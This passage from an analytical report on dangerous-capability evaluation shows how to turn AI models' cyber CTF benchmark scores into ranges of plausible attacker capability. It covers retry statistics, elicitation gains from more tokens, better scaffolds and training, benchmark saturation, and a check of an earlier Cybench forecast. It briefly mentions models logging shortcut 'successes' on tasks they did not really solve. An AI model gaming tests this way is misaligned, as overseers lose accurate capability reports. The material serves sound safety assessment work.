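An attacker who can retry has a better chance than this rate suggests, as the last column shows:

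| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on success per attempt | Chance of success in five attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 12 | 22% | 71% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 14% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |

After twelve failures, a model's true success rate could still be as high as 22%, and at that rate an attacker with five attempts would succeed 71% of the time. Anthropic allowed 30 attempts in its main cyber tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which gives a much lower upper limit on the success rate for any task the model never solved.

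The bound applies only to that task, with the same model, scaffold and budget. Both agents in Seah and colleagues' exercise failed task 7 of InterCode-CTF in all ten attempts, which would give an upper bound of 26%. But an agent could not download a file that the researchers could open in an ordinary browser, so the bound does not limit what the success rate could have been in a repaired environment.

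Faults in the test environment may be common. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In task 79, the RSA puzzle, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Reviewers who check logs for inflated successes can therefore also find failures that the model didn't cause.

Testers also have to be careful when they pool tasks. If a model fails all 12 attempts at each of 20 tasks, the 240 failures put an upper bound of about 1.2% on its average success rate across those tasks. But its success rate on any one of them could still be as high as 22%.

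### From a score of 40% to a range

In this invented example, a developer runs its open-weight model on 100 CTFs, with five attempts at each task, a simple scaffold and 2 million tokens per attempt. The developer reports an average success rate of 40% per attempt. The model solved 55 tasks at least once. The developer has not published its logs.

The chosen attacker is a team of three experienced security professionals with three months and $100,000 for computing. They can attack an offline copy of their target, so failed attempts have no consequences. The assessor allows them five attempts per task, of 20 million tokens each. At the price AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, all 500 attempts would cost about $4,600, which leaves most of the money for building a scaffold and training the model.

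After correcting for shortcuts and extra attempts, the assessor estimates what share of the tasks still unsolved each further improvement would solve:

new score = old score + share × (100% − old score)

This gives the following results, rounded to whole percentages:

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Remove suspected shortcuts (30%, 15% or 5% of successes) | 28% | 34% | 38% |
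| Allow five attempts | 39% | 47% | 52% |
| Raise the token budget (solves 5%, 20% or 35% of the remaining tasks) | 42% | 57% | 69% |
| Improve the scaffold (0%, 15% or 35%) | 42% | 64% | 80% |
| Train the model further (0%, 5% or 20%) | 42% | 66% | 84% |

All three columns describe the same attacker. They differ only in what the assessor assumes about the model and the test.

The correction for shortcuts comes first because tasks that the model didn't really solve should count as unsolved, and better elicitation may still help with those. The low value assumes about as many unsupported flags as Milner and colleagues found on Cybench, and the central value is close to their overall average. The high value assumes that the developer had already removed most unsupported flags.

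The figures for five attempts take the 55 tasks that the model solved at least once in the developer's own results and reduce them by the same shares for shortcuts. Without that count, the assessor would have to guess these figures. Seah and colleagues found that a model solved 49% and 57% of InterCode tasks in some but not all of its ten attempts, so retries can matter a lot.

Estimates of how much a larger token budget helps vary widely. In Kassianik and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 42% of its remaining failures with a larger budget and GPT-5.5 solved 23%, while Seah and colleagues found almost no benefit. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.1 of 7 steps on AISI's industrial range with 10 million tokens and 1.4 with 100 million. The assessor assumes that more tokens would solve a somewhat smaller share of failures than Kassianik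 and colleagues' results suggest, because five attempts have already solved some of the tasks that one longer attempt would have solved.

For the scaffold, the assessor uses a share between zero and 35%. The low value is zero because a newer scaffold is sometimes no better. The strongest results from 2024 would justify a share above 50%, but the assessor stops at 35% because researchers chose those cases selectively, later re-tests found small gains, and longer runs may already have fixed some of the same failures.

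Training has the smallest central share. OpenAI found no clear gain on professional CTFs, while the largest CTF gain from Feyospace-v1 equals about 20% of the remaining failures. Training often teaches a model to use its tools properly and to keep going, and a better scaffold also helps with both. For a closed model that nobody outside the company can train, the training share would be zero.

Adding the gains separately would count the same tasks several times. If the high shares all applied to the 60% of tasks originally failed, extra attempts would add 15 points, tokens 21, the scaffold 21 and training 12, raising the success rate from 40% to an impossible 109%. Applying each share only to the tasks still unsolved after the previous step prevents this. It could still miss some gains that appear only in combination, such as when a scaffold makes much better use of a large budget.

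The assessor can then write that this team would probably solve about 66% of the tasks, with a plausible range of 42% to 84%. Most of the shares are judgements, so this range is not a statistical confidence interval. Subtracting the corrected score of 34% from the central estimate of 66% gives an elicitation gap of 32 points. Subtracting the published 40% instead would give only 26 points, because that score includes suspected shortcuts.

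If the developer had set an alert threshold at 70%, the published score would look safely below it, but the range would not rule out the model crossing it. A larger token budget accounts for more of the range's width than any other improvement, so the best next test would be a sweep with larger budgets, which needs no new engineering.

### The same method for a score of 95%

Suppose the developer had reported 95%, with 98 tasks solved at least once, and everything else stayed the same. The same calculation gives a range of 70% to 98%, with a central value of 89%. The central value is below the published score because possible shortcuts affect many successes, while better elicitation can add very little.

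The low value is probably too pessimistic, because a model that can score 95% could probably have solved many of the shortcut tasks without the shortcuts. Reviewing the logs and re-running those tasks would narrow the range far more than building another scaffold.

The top of the range also stops being useful, because a score of 98% on these tasks is almost no guide to performance on harder ones. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Memorised flaws may explain part of the difference, and the new flaws may also be harder. Similarly, Epoch AI found that benchmarks with scores near the maximum had hidden Claude Mythos Preview's large lead over GPT-5.5 in developing exploits.

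An assessor with a score of 95% should report that the model has reached the test's ceiling and give no upper estimate of its ability. The assessor should then redo the calculation with a harder test, where a score such as Astra's 39.0% leaves plenty of room for elicitation to raise it.

### Checking an old forecast

A forecast from February 2025 shows how a range based on elicitation can go wrong. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted Cybench scores with low and high elicitation. They projected how the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, would rise over time, then converted those ratings to scores using the relation between ratings and benchmark scores.

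The low-elicitation forecast used in-house results from a simple scaffold limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast also included the best scores published by others. The predicted scores for January 2026 were 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high elicitation. The high-elicitation forecast for reaching 90% was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

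Claude models did better than this much sooner. The first two rows of the table come from Anthropic's reports on its models, and the third from *Section 3*, an online summary of its report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic left out some of the 40 tasks, so the last column counts every omitted task as a failure:

| Model | Date | Tasks run | Score with one attempt | Lowest possible score on all 40 |
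|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 39 | 82% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37 | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 35 | 100% | 88% |

The forecast for January 2026 was clearly too low, even for high elicitation. Opus 4.6 also passed 90% ten months before the expected date and two months before the forecast interval began, though only on the tasks Anthropic ran. The choice of tasks matters, since Opus 4.5's score rose from 79% to 89% across Anthropic's later reports as the task set shrank.

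Better scaffolds probably do not explain most of the error. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 a fairly simple set-up with a code editor, a command line and standard security programs. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their forecast mostly to models from before reasoning training became common, and warned that such training could make progress faster than they predicted. Running Opus 4.5 in their original scaffold, with the same limits, would show how much of the error came from the model.

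The forecast's low- and high-elicitation estimates also differed by only 11 points on Cybench, compared with 33 on a software benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues thought the gap was smaller because people had put much less effort into improving Cybench scores. A high estimate based on the best published results can therefore be too low because few people have tried to improve those results.

Milner and colleagues' results would have led to the opposite verdict on the forecast. The six models they tested, all from 2026, had a median success rate of 36% on Cybench, well below even the low forecast. They capped spending at $3 per attempt, and some of the target machines were unreachable. Anyone who checks a forecast against a later score needs to know how the test was set up.
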